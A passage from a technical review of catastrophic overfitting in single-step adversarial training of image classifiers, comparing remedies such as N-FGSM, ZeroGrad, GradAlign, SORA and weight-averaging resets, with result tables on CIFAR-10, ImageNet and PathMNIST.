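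*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) describes a third explanation, from Li and colleagues (2020). They noticed that testing after every batch reveals brief drops in robust accuracy even in successful FGSM-RS runs. They suggested that the random noise helps the network recover, with some chance of failure each time. Their remedy was to switch to PGD training whenever a drop occurs.

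### Stronger noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues put the shrinking argument to a hard test, because their method makes the perturbation longer. They treat noise as a way of varying the training images, and then attack the noisy image. The noise can exceed the budget, and nothing pulls the result back into the box around the clean image. With its default settings, N-FGSM (noise-FGSM) does the following:

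```
draw each value of η uniformly from [−2ε, 2ε]
g = input gradient of the loss at x + η
x_adv = x + η + ε · sign(g)
update the weights, using the weight gradient at x_adv
```

For a red value of 100 and a budget of 8, the noise gives a value between 84 and 116, and the step then adds or subtracts 8. The result can range from 76 to 124, whereas with FGSM-RS it would stay between 92 and 108. Training takes the same amount of computation as with plain FGSM.

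Clipping would undo much of this. If strong noise pushes a value far outside the box, clipping puts it at the edge regardless of the gradient step, so the perturbation becomes more like pure noise. In experiments at 8/255, clipping lowered robustness, and the drop was larger with stronger noise.

The expected squared length of the N-FGSM perturbation is $\frac{7}{3}n\epsilon^2$, nearly three times that of FGSM-RS. A defender of the shrinking argument could reply that only the length of the gradient step should count, because the linear approximation only has to hold from the point where the attack computes its gradient. The table gives both lengths in pixel units, as root-mean-square changes per value. The gradient step length for FGSM-RS is calculated assuming that the noise does not affect the signs of the gradient.

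| Attack in training, budget 8 | Whole perturbation | Gradient step alone | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.0 | 8.0 | collapses |
| FGSM-RS | 7.1 | 7.6 | stable |
| N-FGSM | 12.2 | 8.0 | stable |

N-FGSM takes the same gradient step as FGSM and still avoids the collapse, so shrinking cannot be the reason by either measure. The runs with a step of 7/255 suggest that shrinking is one way to avoid a collapse, but it isn't the only one.

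Step length still matters for a given amount of noise. De Jorge and colleagues varied both at 8/255 and measured accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Largest noise per value | Step 0.75ε | Step ε | Step 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 44.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| ε | 44.4% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| 2ε | 44.4% | 48.1% | 49.8% |

With noise up to $\epsilon$, a step of $1.5\epsilon$ also caused a collapse. Gaussian noise gave almost the same results as uniform noise with the same standard deviation. In harder settings, de Jorge and colleagues shortened the step as well. On ImageNet, they used a step of 4/255 for a budget of 6/255. For a WideResNet on SVHN with budgets of 10/255 and 12/255, shortening the step worked better than adding more noise.

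Their plots show a nearly linear loss after N-FGSM training, as after GradAlign training, so the noise seems to preserve linearity indirectly. This would make sense if the Laplace-like filter is typical of what goes wrong, because a filter that amplifies noise hurts a network when every training image is noisy. Noise without the gradient step gave little robustness except at very small budgets.

N-FGSM also needs less tuning than GradAlign. De Jorge and colleagues kept the same noise level in all but one of their ResNet-18 experiments, but had to change GradAlign's penalty for each budget. For the WideResNet on SVHN at 6/255 and above, they found no GradAlign setting that worked, and some runs produced a nearly constant classifier.

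On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 6/255, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM-RS reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that FGSM-RS collapsed at this budget and plain FGSM did not. The new result strengthens the suspicion that their finding was due to chance.

### Dropping unreliable gradient entries

FGSM moves a pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ even if its gradient entry is almost zero. Such an entry can easily have the opposite sign elsewhere in the box or after the next weight update, and a flipped sign changes the pixel's perturbation by $2\epsilon$. Golgooni and colleagues therefore proposed ZeroGrad, which starts from a random point in the box, sets the 35% of gradient entries with the smallest absolute values to zero, takes a step of $2\epsilon$ along the signs of the rest, and clips the result to the box.

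Dropping the smallest gradient entries barely weakens the attack to first order. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, dropping the third entry reduces the gain in loss from 0.071 to 0.070.

MultiGrad, their second method, tests reliability directly by computing the gradient at three random points of the box and changing only the values for which all three signs agree. The three gradients can be computed in parallel, but the total computation is twice that of FGSM training.

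At $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS with its usual step of $1.25\epsilon$ collapsed to 0.0% accuracy under PGD. ZeroGrad (with 45% of the gradient entries set to zero) reached 25.1%, MultiGrad 25.3% and GradAlign 24.5%. FGSM-RS with a shorter step of $\epsilon$ reached 23.8%.

Golgooni and colleagues try to explain why the collapse is so sudden. The sign function jumps at zero, so its derivative there is infinite. They argue that when training nears a minimum where some gradient entry is zero, the weight update must become enormous to balance this infinite term. This assumes that training is heading for a minimum of the loss that includes the effect of the weights on the perturbation. But the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, so there is no reason for the two terms to balance. The researchers did observe a large change in the weights in the same epoch as the collapse,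 but the collapse could have caused it.

ZeroGrad also shortens the perturbation. The 65% of values that take the step end at the edge of the box, and the rest keep their random start. At a budget of 8, this gives a root-mean-square change of 7.0 units, almost the same as FGSM-RS with its usual step. ZeroGrad's success is therefore weak evidence that small gradient entries are the problem.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using de Jorge and colleagues' results with a ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The compute figures come from counting forward-backward passes, except for GradAlign's, which is a measured time.

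| Training | Cost (FGSM = 1) | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 86.4% / 0.0% | 77.1% / 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 84.1% / 46.1% | 76.7% / 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' step length | 1.5 | 89.0% / 33.0% | 90.5% / 1.9% |
| ZeroGrad | 1 | 82.6% / 47.1% | 75.4% / 13.1% |
| MultiGrad | 2 | 82.3% / 47.3% | 71.4% / 16.4% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 81.9% / 48.1% | 61.3% / 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.6% / 48.1% | 63.2% / 27.7% |
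| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 80.7% / 51.3% | 62.1% / 32.2% |

At 8/255, most of the remedies are within about a point of each other. The gaps are larger at 16/255, where only N-FGSM and GradAlign come close to PGD-10. MultiGrad's average there comes from runs that differ widely, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

### Penalizing attacks that backfire: AAER and ELLE

Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls images whose loss falls after an FGSM step abnormal adversarial examples. It describes a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few of these examples, training on them distorts the boundary further, and the next batch contains more. In a run at 16/255, the collapse came in epoch 9, and the number of abnormal examples was closely tied to its onset.

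Lin's remedy, AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularization), adds a loss term that penalizes such examples. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, *SORA* reports 17.2% accuracy for AAER under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and 0.0% for plain FGSM.

Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE in 2024. Like GradAlign, it penalizes nonlinearity directly. It is one of the few earlier methods that stayed robust on the medical images used in *SORA*, though it needed substantially more time or memory than the fastest methods.

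### Changing the norm

Catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly under $L_\infty$ budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari start from this observation in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They train with a one-step $L_p$ attack, which lies between the $L_2$ step and FGSM, and choose $p$ separately for each image.

Their explanation is that collapse occurs when a few pixel values account for most of the gradient and the attack nevertheless moves all of them equally. They measure how widely the gradient is spread with a version of the participation ratio, a quantity from quantum mechanics:

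$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

The participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}_1$ equals the number of input values $n$ if all gradient entries have the same absolute value, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), it is 1.7 out of a possible 3. The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/n}$, which is 0.76 in this example. A gradient concentrated in a few of many entries therefore points in a very different direction from the FGSM step. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the ratio dropped sharply at the onset of catastrophic overfitting.

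With a fixed norm, networks trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed for $p$ of 32 or more, while small values of $p$ were safe but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD. The adaptive rule sets the dual exponent $q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, to

$$q = 1 + \frac{\tau\sqrt{n/\mathrm{PR}_1} - 1}{\Delta H} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest cosine the rule should allow between the gradient and the step, and $\Delta H$, the entropy gap, is a second measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. A concentrated gradient raises $q$, which lowers $p$ and brings the step closer to the gradient's direction. The rule adds only about 2% overhead to FGSM training.

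*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that adaptive training reached 19.8% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet at 6/255, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM. At 2/255, the two were almost equal (37.9% and 38.1%). The comparison is rough because the N-FGSM numbers come from de Jorge and colleagues, who used a different learning-rate schedule.

Lowering $p$ while keeping $\epsilon$ the same also makes the perturbation smaller, because the $L_p$ norm of the step has to equal $\epsilon$. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, a step with $p = 32$ changes each value by $0.78\epsilon$ and one with $p = 16$ by $0.61\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 8$ pixel units, these changes are 6.2 and 4.8 units. Part of the benefit of lowering $p$ may therefore come from the smaller perturbation.

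### SORA: a step length from the curvature

The methods so far respond to curvature indirectly. *SORA* estimates it and sets the step accordingly. Let $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$. If the loss is quadratic, a step of length $\alpha$ along $s$ changes it by

$$\alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, s^\top H s .$$

If the loss curves downwards along the step, so that $s^\top H s$ is negative, the gain is largest at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1 / (s^\top H s)$. The Hessian $H$ is not needed for this. A second gradient $g'$, taken a distance $\alpha_0$ along the step, satisfies $s^\top g' = \|g\|_1 + \alpha_0\, s^\top H s$, so

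$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{s^\top g'}{\|g\|_1} .$$

The ratio $v$ is 1 if the slope of the loss stays the same along the step, 0 if the loss has levelled off by the end of the step, and negative if the loss is falling by then.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already runs a backward pass at the attacked image, and extending that pass by one layer gives the input gradient there. This gradient comes too late to change the attack on the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of $v$ to set the step for the next one. It fixes $\alpha_0$ at 0.02 and caps $\alpha^*$ at $2\epsilon$. With a budget of 8/255, SORA therefore takes the maximum step of 16 pixel units when $v$ is above about 0.68. The step is limited to about 10 units at $v = 0.5$ and about 5 at $v = 0$.

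The attack starts at a random point in the box. It then moves each value by a random amount between 0 and $\alpha^*$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, without clipping the result back to the box.

On CIFAR-10, $\alpha^*$ stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so good results there barely test the adaptive rule. PathMNIST, a set of medical images, is a better test because the step length kept changing. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

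| Training on PathMNIST | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% |

N-FGSM and AAER prevent collapse on the standard datasets but fail almost completely on PathMNIST. Each method used one set of hyperparameters for all datasets, which might have put N-FGSM at a disadvantage. However, *SORA* also reports a search over settings for the earlier methods, which found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant drop in performance elsewhere, for example on CIFAR-10.

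On PathMNIST, removing the curvature-based step length lowered the full method's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random step lengths for individual values instead lowered it by only 0.2 points. This is at odds with the paper's emphasis on variety in the perturbations, and supports the simpler view that a single step fails when it is too long for the curvature.

### Cause or symptom?

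Most of these remedies change the attack. N-FGSM adds noise, ZeroGrad drops part of the gradient, adaptive norms reshape the step, and SORA adjusts its length. When the loss stays nearly linear under such a method, it is hard to tell whether linearity prevented the collapse or whether something else both preserved linearity and prevented the collapse.

GradAlign comes closest to changing only local linearity. It uses the same FGSM attack, perturbation budget and data as the training that collapses, and adds only a penalty on misaligned gradients. This prevents the collapse, so the loss of linearity must be a necessary part of it.

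However, this is almost true by definition, because a small local linearity error means that FGSM finds close to the highest loss in the box. Any penalty that kept the loss linear would prevent catastrophic overfitting, whatever its cause, so GradAlign's success doesn't explain why the loss becomes nonlinear during training. The penalty also changes the weights, and may stop the network from learning noise-sensitive filters that would do harm in other ways.

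In the run that *SORA* tracked, gradient alignment fell before the accuracies diverged, which gives some support to the idea that loss of local linearity plays a causal role in catastrophic overfitting. The share of abnormal adversarial examples changed later than the alignment, which suggests that these examples worsen a collapse already under way. But a small change in the network can alter a cosine long before it changes any prediction, so the fall in alignment need not have caused the later changes.

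Reduced local linearity is not enough to cause catastrophic overfitting, either. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment declined gradually over the epochs, as it does in PGD training, and robustness did not suddenly drop. Durgule's more robust Fashion-MNIST network, which was trained with PGD, also had poorly aligned gradients. Nonlinearity does harm when the training attack is too simple to find the points where the loss is high.

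How the decision boundary is distorted depends on the training attack. When FGSM training collapses, a new boundary forms along the direction of the step, as Kim and colleagues describe. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, produced a collapse with a different attack and found a totally different boundary.

The evidence best fits the explanation that models lose robustness because the loss stops being locally linear. A single gradient step then no longer finds the damaging perturbations, and training on harmless ones makes the loss even less linear. This does not explain why local linearity breaks down in the first place. The cause may be the training data, the patterns that FGSM adds to images, or the way the weights change.

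## Catastrophic overfitting explained by data, attack patterns and weight drift

To find out what makes the loss so strongly curved, researchers have experimented with the training images, the attack and the weights.

### Inducing a collapse by changing the images

It is hard to tell causes from side effects by watching a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, therefore changed the data and left the training method alone. To each CIFAR-10 image $x$ with label $y$ they added a pattern that depends only on the label:

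$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y) .$$

Each class has its own pattern $v(y)$, a coarse arrangement of light and dark areas. Every value in the pattern is +1 or −1, so it moves every pixel value up or down by $\beta$.

The pattern's usefulness depends on its strength $\beta$ relative to the attacker's budget $\epsilon$. Where the patterns of two classes differ, one adds $\beta$ and the other subtracts it, so an attacker with $\epsilon \ge \beta$ can move both values to the midpoint and erase the difference. A pattern much weaker than the budget is therefore useless under attack, while a much stronger one is enough to classify the image by itself. When $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are about equal, the pattern makes clean images easy to classify, but the underlying image interferes too much for the pattern to be reliable under attack.

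Without the pattern, FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255 did not collapse. Robust accuracy stayed about the same when the pattern's strength $\beta$ was much smaller than the budget $\epsilon$, and it was high when $\beta$ was much larger. When $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Since only the pattern had changed, the collapse must be due to the data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found the same effect on four other datasets, with a larger network and under L2 budgets.

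To see what the networks had learned, they then tested each one on images with the right pattern, no pattern, or the pattern of a wrong class, using $\beta = 8/255$ and $\epsilon = 6/255$. A network with ordinary training used only the patterns. It was almost perfect with the right pattern, no better than chance with no pattern, and almost always wrong with a wrong-class pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the pictures. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then behaved like the one with ordinary training.

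Curvature rose steeply in both kinds of adversarial training before epoch 8. It then levelled off in PGD training but kept climbing in FGSM training, where it ended about 100 times as high. The same two phases appeared on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that curvature rises early because the network needs a more nonlinear function to combine an easy feature with harder ones. Once the curvature is too high for the single-step attack to work, training no longer enforces robustness, and the network goes back to using only the easy feature.

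A control experiment supports this explanation. Before adding the patterns, the researchers removed from each picture the part that overlaps with them, so that a network had no need to combine the two. Training then did not collapse at any of the budgets and pattern strengths tried earlier, and curvature stayed low. The control is imperfect because the patterns consist of coarse light and dark areas, which also make up much of a natural image, so removing the overlap changes the pictures as well.

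The evidence is weaker for natural images, because no one added the features that would have to have the same effect as the pattern. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a low-pass filter to remove fine detail from CIFAR-10 images. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Budget and images | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 85.6% / 0.0% | 80.9% / 50.6% |
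| 8/255, filtered | 81.1% / 47.0% | 80.3% / 49.7% |
| 16/255, original | 76.3% / 0.0% | 68.0% / 29.2% |
| 16/255, filtered | 78.6% / 0.0% | 66.9% / 28.4% |

Filtering the data prevented the collapse at 8/255 without changing the attack or the loss. It didn't prevent the collapse at 16/255, so fine detail can't be the only natural feature involved. GradAlign and N-FGSM also prevented the collapse on images with added patterns, but they needed stronger settings for some pattern strengths.

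### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies features that occur in unaltered images. A cross-class feature belongs to more than one class. For example, wheels don't distinguish a truck from an automobile, but they help rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10.

To measure how much a network uses such features, Wei and colleagues start from its last layer, where a class's score is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. They average each term of this sum over the attacked test images of a class, which shows which features that class's score depends on. They then compute the cosine between these lists of averages for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. The total would be 90 if all ten classes used exactly the same features.

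In PGD training at 8/255, the total fell from 25.6 at the most robust epoch to 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting cross-class features is one of the mechanisms behind the collapse.

Their figures fit at least as well with the low total being a side effect. The PGD-trained network lost almost two-thirds of its total, yet its robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. Networks trained on clean images also had much lower totals than adversarially trained ones, so one would expect a low total once the training attack has stopped working. Their remedy, soft labels from a second network, targets robust overfitting.

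### Learning to read the attack

He and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the perturbation. An FGSM image contains information about both the picture and the network, because the perturbation comes from the network's own gradient, which is computed using the label. They call it self-fitting when a network learns to classify by the information about itself. Their random-label test, described under label leaking, leaves little doubt that collapsed networks do this.

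It is less clear whether self-fitting comes before the collapse. The share of images that the network assigned to the random label kept rising afterward. At 8/255 it never went much above 40%, even though the network had lost all robustness to PGD. The network may have lost its robustness for another reason and then learned to use the information in the perturbations.

In an experiment that comes closer to testing the cause, He and colleagues set the parameters of a collapsed ResNet18's most variable first-layer channel to zero and continued training. Robustness to PGD returned quickly and lasted for some epochs before the next collapse. In a healthy ResNet18, removing the most variable channel lowered accuracy under FGSM by only 2.6 points, so the channel had become important during the collapse. It evidently helps keep a network collapsed, but the network can collapse again without it.

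They also tried to prevent the collapse with a stronger starting point, running seven steps of PGD at 16/255 before the usual single step. The network sometimes regained its robustness but still collapsed in the end. Aligning the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the FGSM image, rather than at a random point as GradAlign does, did not help either. He et al. suggest that the FGSM image already contains the information that the penalty is supposed to suppress. They ran these experiments without weight decay to make the collapse reliable, which may also have made self-fitting stronger than usual.

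*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* proposes LIET (label information elimination training), which follows from this account. If a perturbation made for one image can carry that image's label over to another, some of its label information must be independent of the image, and LIET tries to remove that part. LIET is among the strongest fast methods in Pan's comparison. But removing label information also changes the attack, so LIET's success doesn't establish that this information caused the collapse.

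### Collapse as a self-made backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small fixed mark, to some training images, and the network learns to assign every image with the trigger to a chosen class. Similarly, the publisher of a dataset can make it unlearnable by perturbing every image, so that a network trained on it learns the perturbations instead of the image content. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak version of this, in which FGSM supplies a trigger for each class.

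To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the loss that pushes each perturbation away from its class average. At 16/255, this prevented the collapse of FGSM-RS. Final accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 0.0% to 34.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.0% to 16.6% on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained with the added term reached 14.8% on CIFAR-10 and 8.2% on CIFAR-100.

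Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with class triggers. In a healthy network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. After the collapse, the groups overlapped so much that the measured distance between them was zero. If the perturbations carried class triggers, they should be easy to sort by class. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

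Their other remedy acts on the weights. In collapsed networks, they found some weights that were unusually far from the typical size in their layer. For a weight $w$ in a layer whose weights have an average absolute value of $\bar{w}$, they add the penalty

$$\exp\left(\frac{|w-\bar{w}|}{\bar{w}} - 10\right)|w-\bar{w}| ,$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential factor is about 0.0001 for a weight that differs from $\bar{w}$ by $\bar{w}$ itself, 1 at ten times that distance and 7.4 at twelve times. Ordinary weights are therefore almost unaffected. With this penalty, all three FGSM-RS runs at 16/255 stayed stable and ended with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary L2 penalty on all weights did not prevent the loss of robustness. All three GradAlign runs also collapsed in this set-up, although de Jorge and colleagues had used GradAlign successfully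 at the same budget, so the training settings clearly matter.

The best evidence for the analogy comes from applying the same penalty to unlearnable data. Ordinary training on images with class-wise perturbations of 6/255 gave 10.1% accuracy on clean images, and adding the penalty raised this to 86.5%. With perturbations of 8/255, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.6%.

Zhao and colleagues also borrowed a method for repairing backdoored networks. After a collapse, they trained the network on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM-RS. When they updated all the weights during the clean epoch, none of three runs collapsed again, and final accuracy under PGD-10 was 34.4%. Three variants were equally stable, but a fourth, which updated only the first layers, failed every time. Even so, Zhao and colleagues describe the benefit as short-lived because the collapse tends to recur.

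The data and the attack alone do not easily explain these results. Both were the same after the clean epoch as before the first collapse, yet most runs remained robust. Either the position of the weights matters, or the runs resumed at a safer point in the training schedule.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the random start with a prior-guided one. Instead of drawing noise, it starts from perturbations found earlier in training. A version called FGSM-MEP, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, handles each image as follows:

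1. Take a running average of the perturbations from earlier epochs as the start, $\delta_0$.
2. Compute the gradient at $x + \delta_0$, take one FGSM step and clip the result to get $\delta$.
3. Train on $x + \delta$, with an added penalty $\beta\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_0)\|_2^2$ on the difference between the network's outputs $f$ at the two points. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

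Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs strengthens the attack without another gradient computation, but the program has to store them between epochs. The penalty discourages sharp changes in the model's output between the start and end of the attack step.

FGSM-MEP still collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255, ending with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they added the weight penalty, it remained stable and reached 22.2%, compared with 15.7% for FGSM-RS with the same penalty. A good start therefore improves robustness when training is stable but doesn't ensure stability, as the failure of He and colleagues' seven-step start also suggests.

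### Images the network already gets wrong

A fixed budget sets the same perturbation limit for every image. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, some of the same researchers (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which images make training unstable. They sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence in the true class, divided it into four groups, and raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training collapsed when they raised the budget for low-confidence images, most of which the network misclassified, but not when they raised it for high-confidence images.

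With 32 groups of four images each, even a budget of 12/255 for a low-confidence group could cause a collapse. Lowering the budget to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong attack on an image the network already misclassifies reinforces the error, and that the network then reduces the loss by learning cues from the perturbation instead of from the image.

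This is an intervention, like adding patterns to the images, and it shows that a few low-confidence images can destabilize training, but not that they start the collapse when every image has the same budget. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* reports a correlation between training loss and catastrophic overfitting, and its method treats images differently during training according to their loss.

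The remedy, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), gives the roughly eight lowest-confidence images in each batch a budget near 4/255, the roughly eight highest-confidence images a budget near 12/255, and the rest 8/255. It also adjusts the target labels of misclassified images and penalizes changes in the model's output along the attack step. On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 60.4% accuracy under PGD-10, five points more than FGSM-PGI, but its 48.1% under AutoAttack was half a point less than FGSM-PGI. Most of the gain under PGD therefore comes from that attack failing, not from greater robustness.

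### Weights that drift away

Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a recent single-author preprint, asks why training does not return to the robust weights it had a few batches earlier. Pan compared the current weights $w$ with their exponential moving average (EMA), which the training program updates after every batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w .$$

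During the 100 batches of plain FGSM training in which the current weights fell from 44% to 11% accuracy under PGD-10, the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD perturbation dropped from 0.82 to 0.00 for the current weights but stayed at 0.75 or above for the averaged weights.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, computing new FGSM perturbations at each point:

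$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints around the collapse. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with most of the drop beyond $\alpha = 0.6$. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss than the robust end. Pan concludes that the weights drifted along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat, so no gradient pulled them back, and that they did not move to a better solution.

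A 7.5% variation in the loss may be larger than it sounds. Pan trains with label smoothing of 0.4, which in its standard form lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to 0.64. A perfect network then has a loss of about 1.44, and one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of a typical value such as 1.9 is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range from 1.44 to 2.30.

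The averaged weights also stay robust partly because they lag behind the current weights. After 100 batches, 95% of the average still comes from older weights. If the weights jumped to a collapsed point and stayed there, then at about 380 batches per epoch the average would cover 60% of the distance in roughly five epochs and 80% in eight. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and not at all in seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check. Delay could explain many of the later collapses, but probably not the seven averages that survived.

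### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan replaces the current weights with the averaged ones whenever his 8-point alarm goes off. He also trains the network with a penalty on differences between its outputs on clean and attacked images. The penalty requires an extra forward pass on the clean images, and a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest fast methods and about two for PGD training.

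Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The four runs with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. On the run that set off the alarm, resetting at a fixed epoch instead of at the alarm worked almost as well, giving 50.0%. Changing the loss at the alarm without resetting the weights gave 7.1%. So on this run, the protection came from returning to the averaged weights.

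But the reset rescued only one of the two collapsing runs. When Pan repeated the other with the reset available, the alarm never went off and the run stayed robust anyway. Pan acknowledges that adding measurements changes the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the alarm did not go off in any of the main runs, so those results don't test the reset.

The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where it gives 38.3% under AutoAttack, about what the benchmark reports for the method without it. When Pan removed the limit on the number of resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. He attributes this to the weights in plain FGSM training drifting steadily in one direction, which moves their average too. This explanation conflicts with his theory, which assumes that the drift has no steady direction and so largely cancels in the average.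 He measured the drift in plain FGSM training, where by his own account this assumption is false, and tested the remedy on a different method.

Li and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that briefly switching to PGD lets the network recover from catastrophic overfitting, even with plain FGSM and no random start. A few batches of PGD change the direction of training as well as the weights, which may be why they help where a reset does not.

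### Which accounts are compatible?

Several of these accounts describe different stages of the same event. A network may need more curvature to combine easy and hard features, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue. Once that curvature makes the single-step attack ineffective, the network can use the perturbations to predict labels, as He and colleagues observed. The flat training loss that Pan measured would then explain why the network does not recover.

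The finding about low-confidence images also fits Pan's data. Images that the network had classified correctly by only a small margin lost their robustness first, and the order was similar in a second run with a different random seed. The large changes He and colleagues found in one channel are harder to reconcile with Pan's finding that the damage is spread across the network. When Pan restored the layers that had changed most, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. But removing the single channel did not immediately restore robustness either. It only stopped the network from recognizing FGSM images, and robustness returned with further training.

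The accounts conflict over whether collapse helps the network lower its training loss. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues and He and colleagues call it a shortcut, which implies that it does. Pan describes a drift that neither lowers nor raises the loss. His own plain FGSM runs fit the shortcut account better, because all three collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Random drift would probably have produced a wider spread, unless the shared learning rate schedule set the timing.

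One experiment could separate these accounts. Save a network a few hundred batches before it collapses under plain FGSM training at 8/255, and continue training many copies of it with the images in different orders. Divide the copies into three groups:

- **Unchanged training.** If the collapse is a shortcut, most copies should move in similar directions and reach a lower FGSM loss, measured without label smoothing. If it is random drift, the directions and times should vary widely and the loss should stay about the same.
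- **Filtered images.** If fine detail in the images drives the rise in curvature, removing it at this late stage should still prevent the collapse. If the weights are already drifting for another reason, many copies should collapse anyway.
- **Misleading perturbations.** Add to each attacked image a weak copy of the average perturbation for a randomly chosen class, so that the pattern no longer reliably indicates the label. This should prevent the collapse if reading labels causes it. If the network learns to read them only afterwards, accuracy under PGD should still fall, but the network should do worse on FGSM images than an ordinary collapsed one. A fourth group with random noise of the same size would be needed as a control, since noise alone can prevent a collapse.

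## How single-step training compares with multi-step training

Published results for fast training methods are hard to compare because research groups use different networks, schedules and amounts of data. Some leading entries on public leaderboards were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. Pan and Yao therefore put more than twenty methods into one codebase, the FastAT Benchmark, and used each to train models under the same conditions without extra data.

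### The FastAT Benchmark

Each method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, three times with different random seeds. All runs use label smoothing and keep a running average of the weights. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for about half the methods, with standard deviations for AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
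| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 48.8% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
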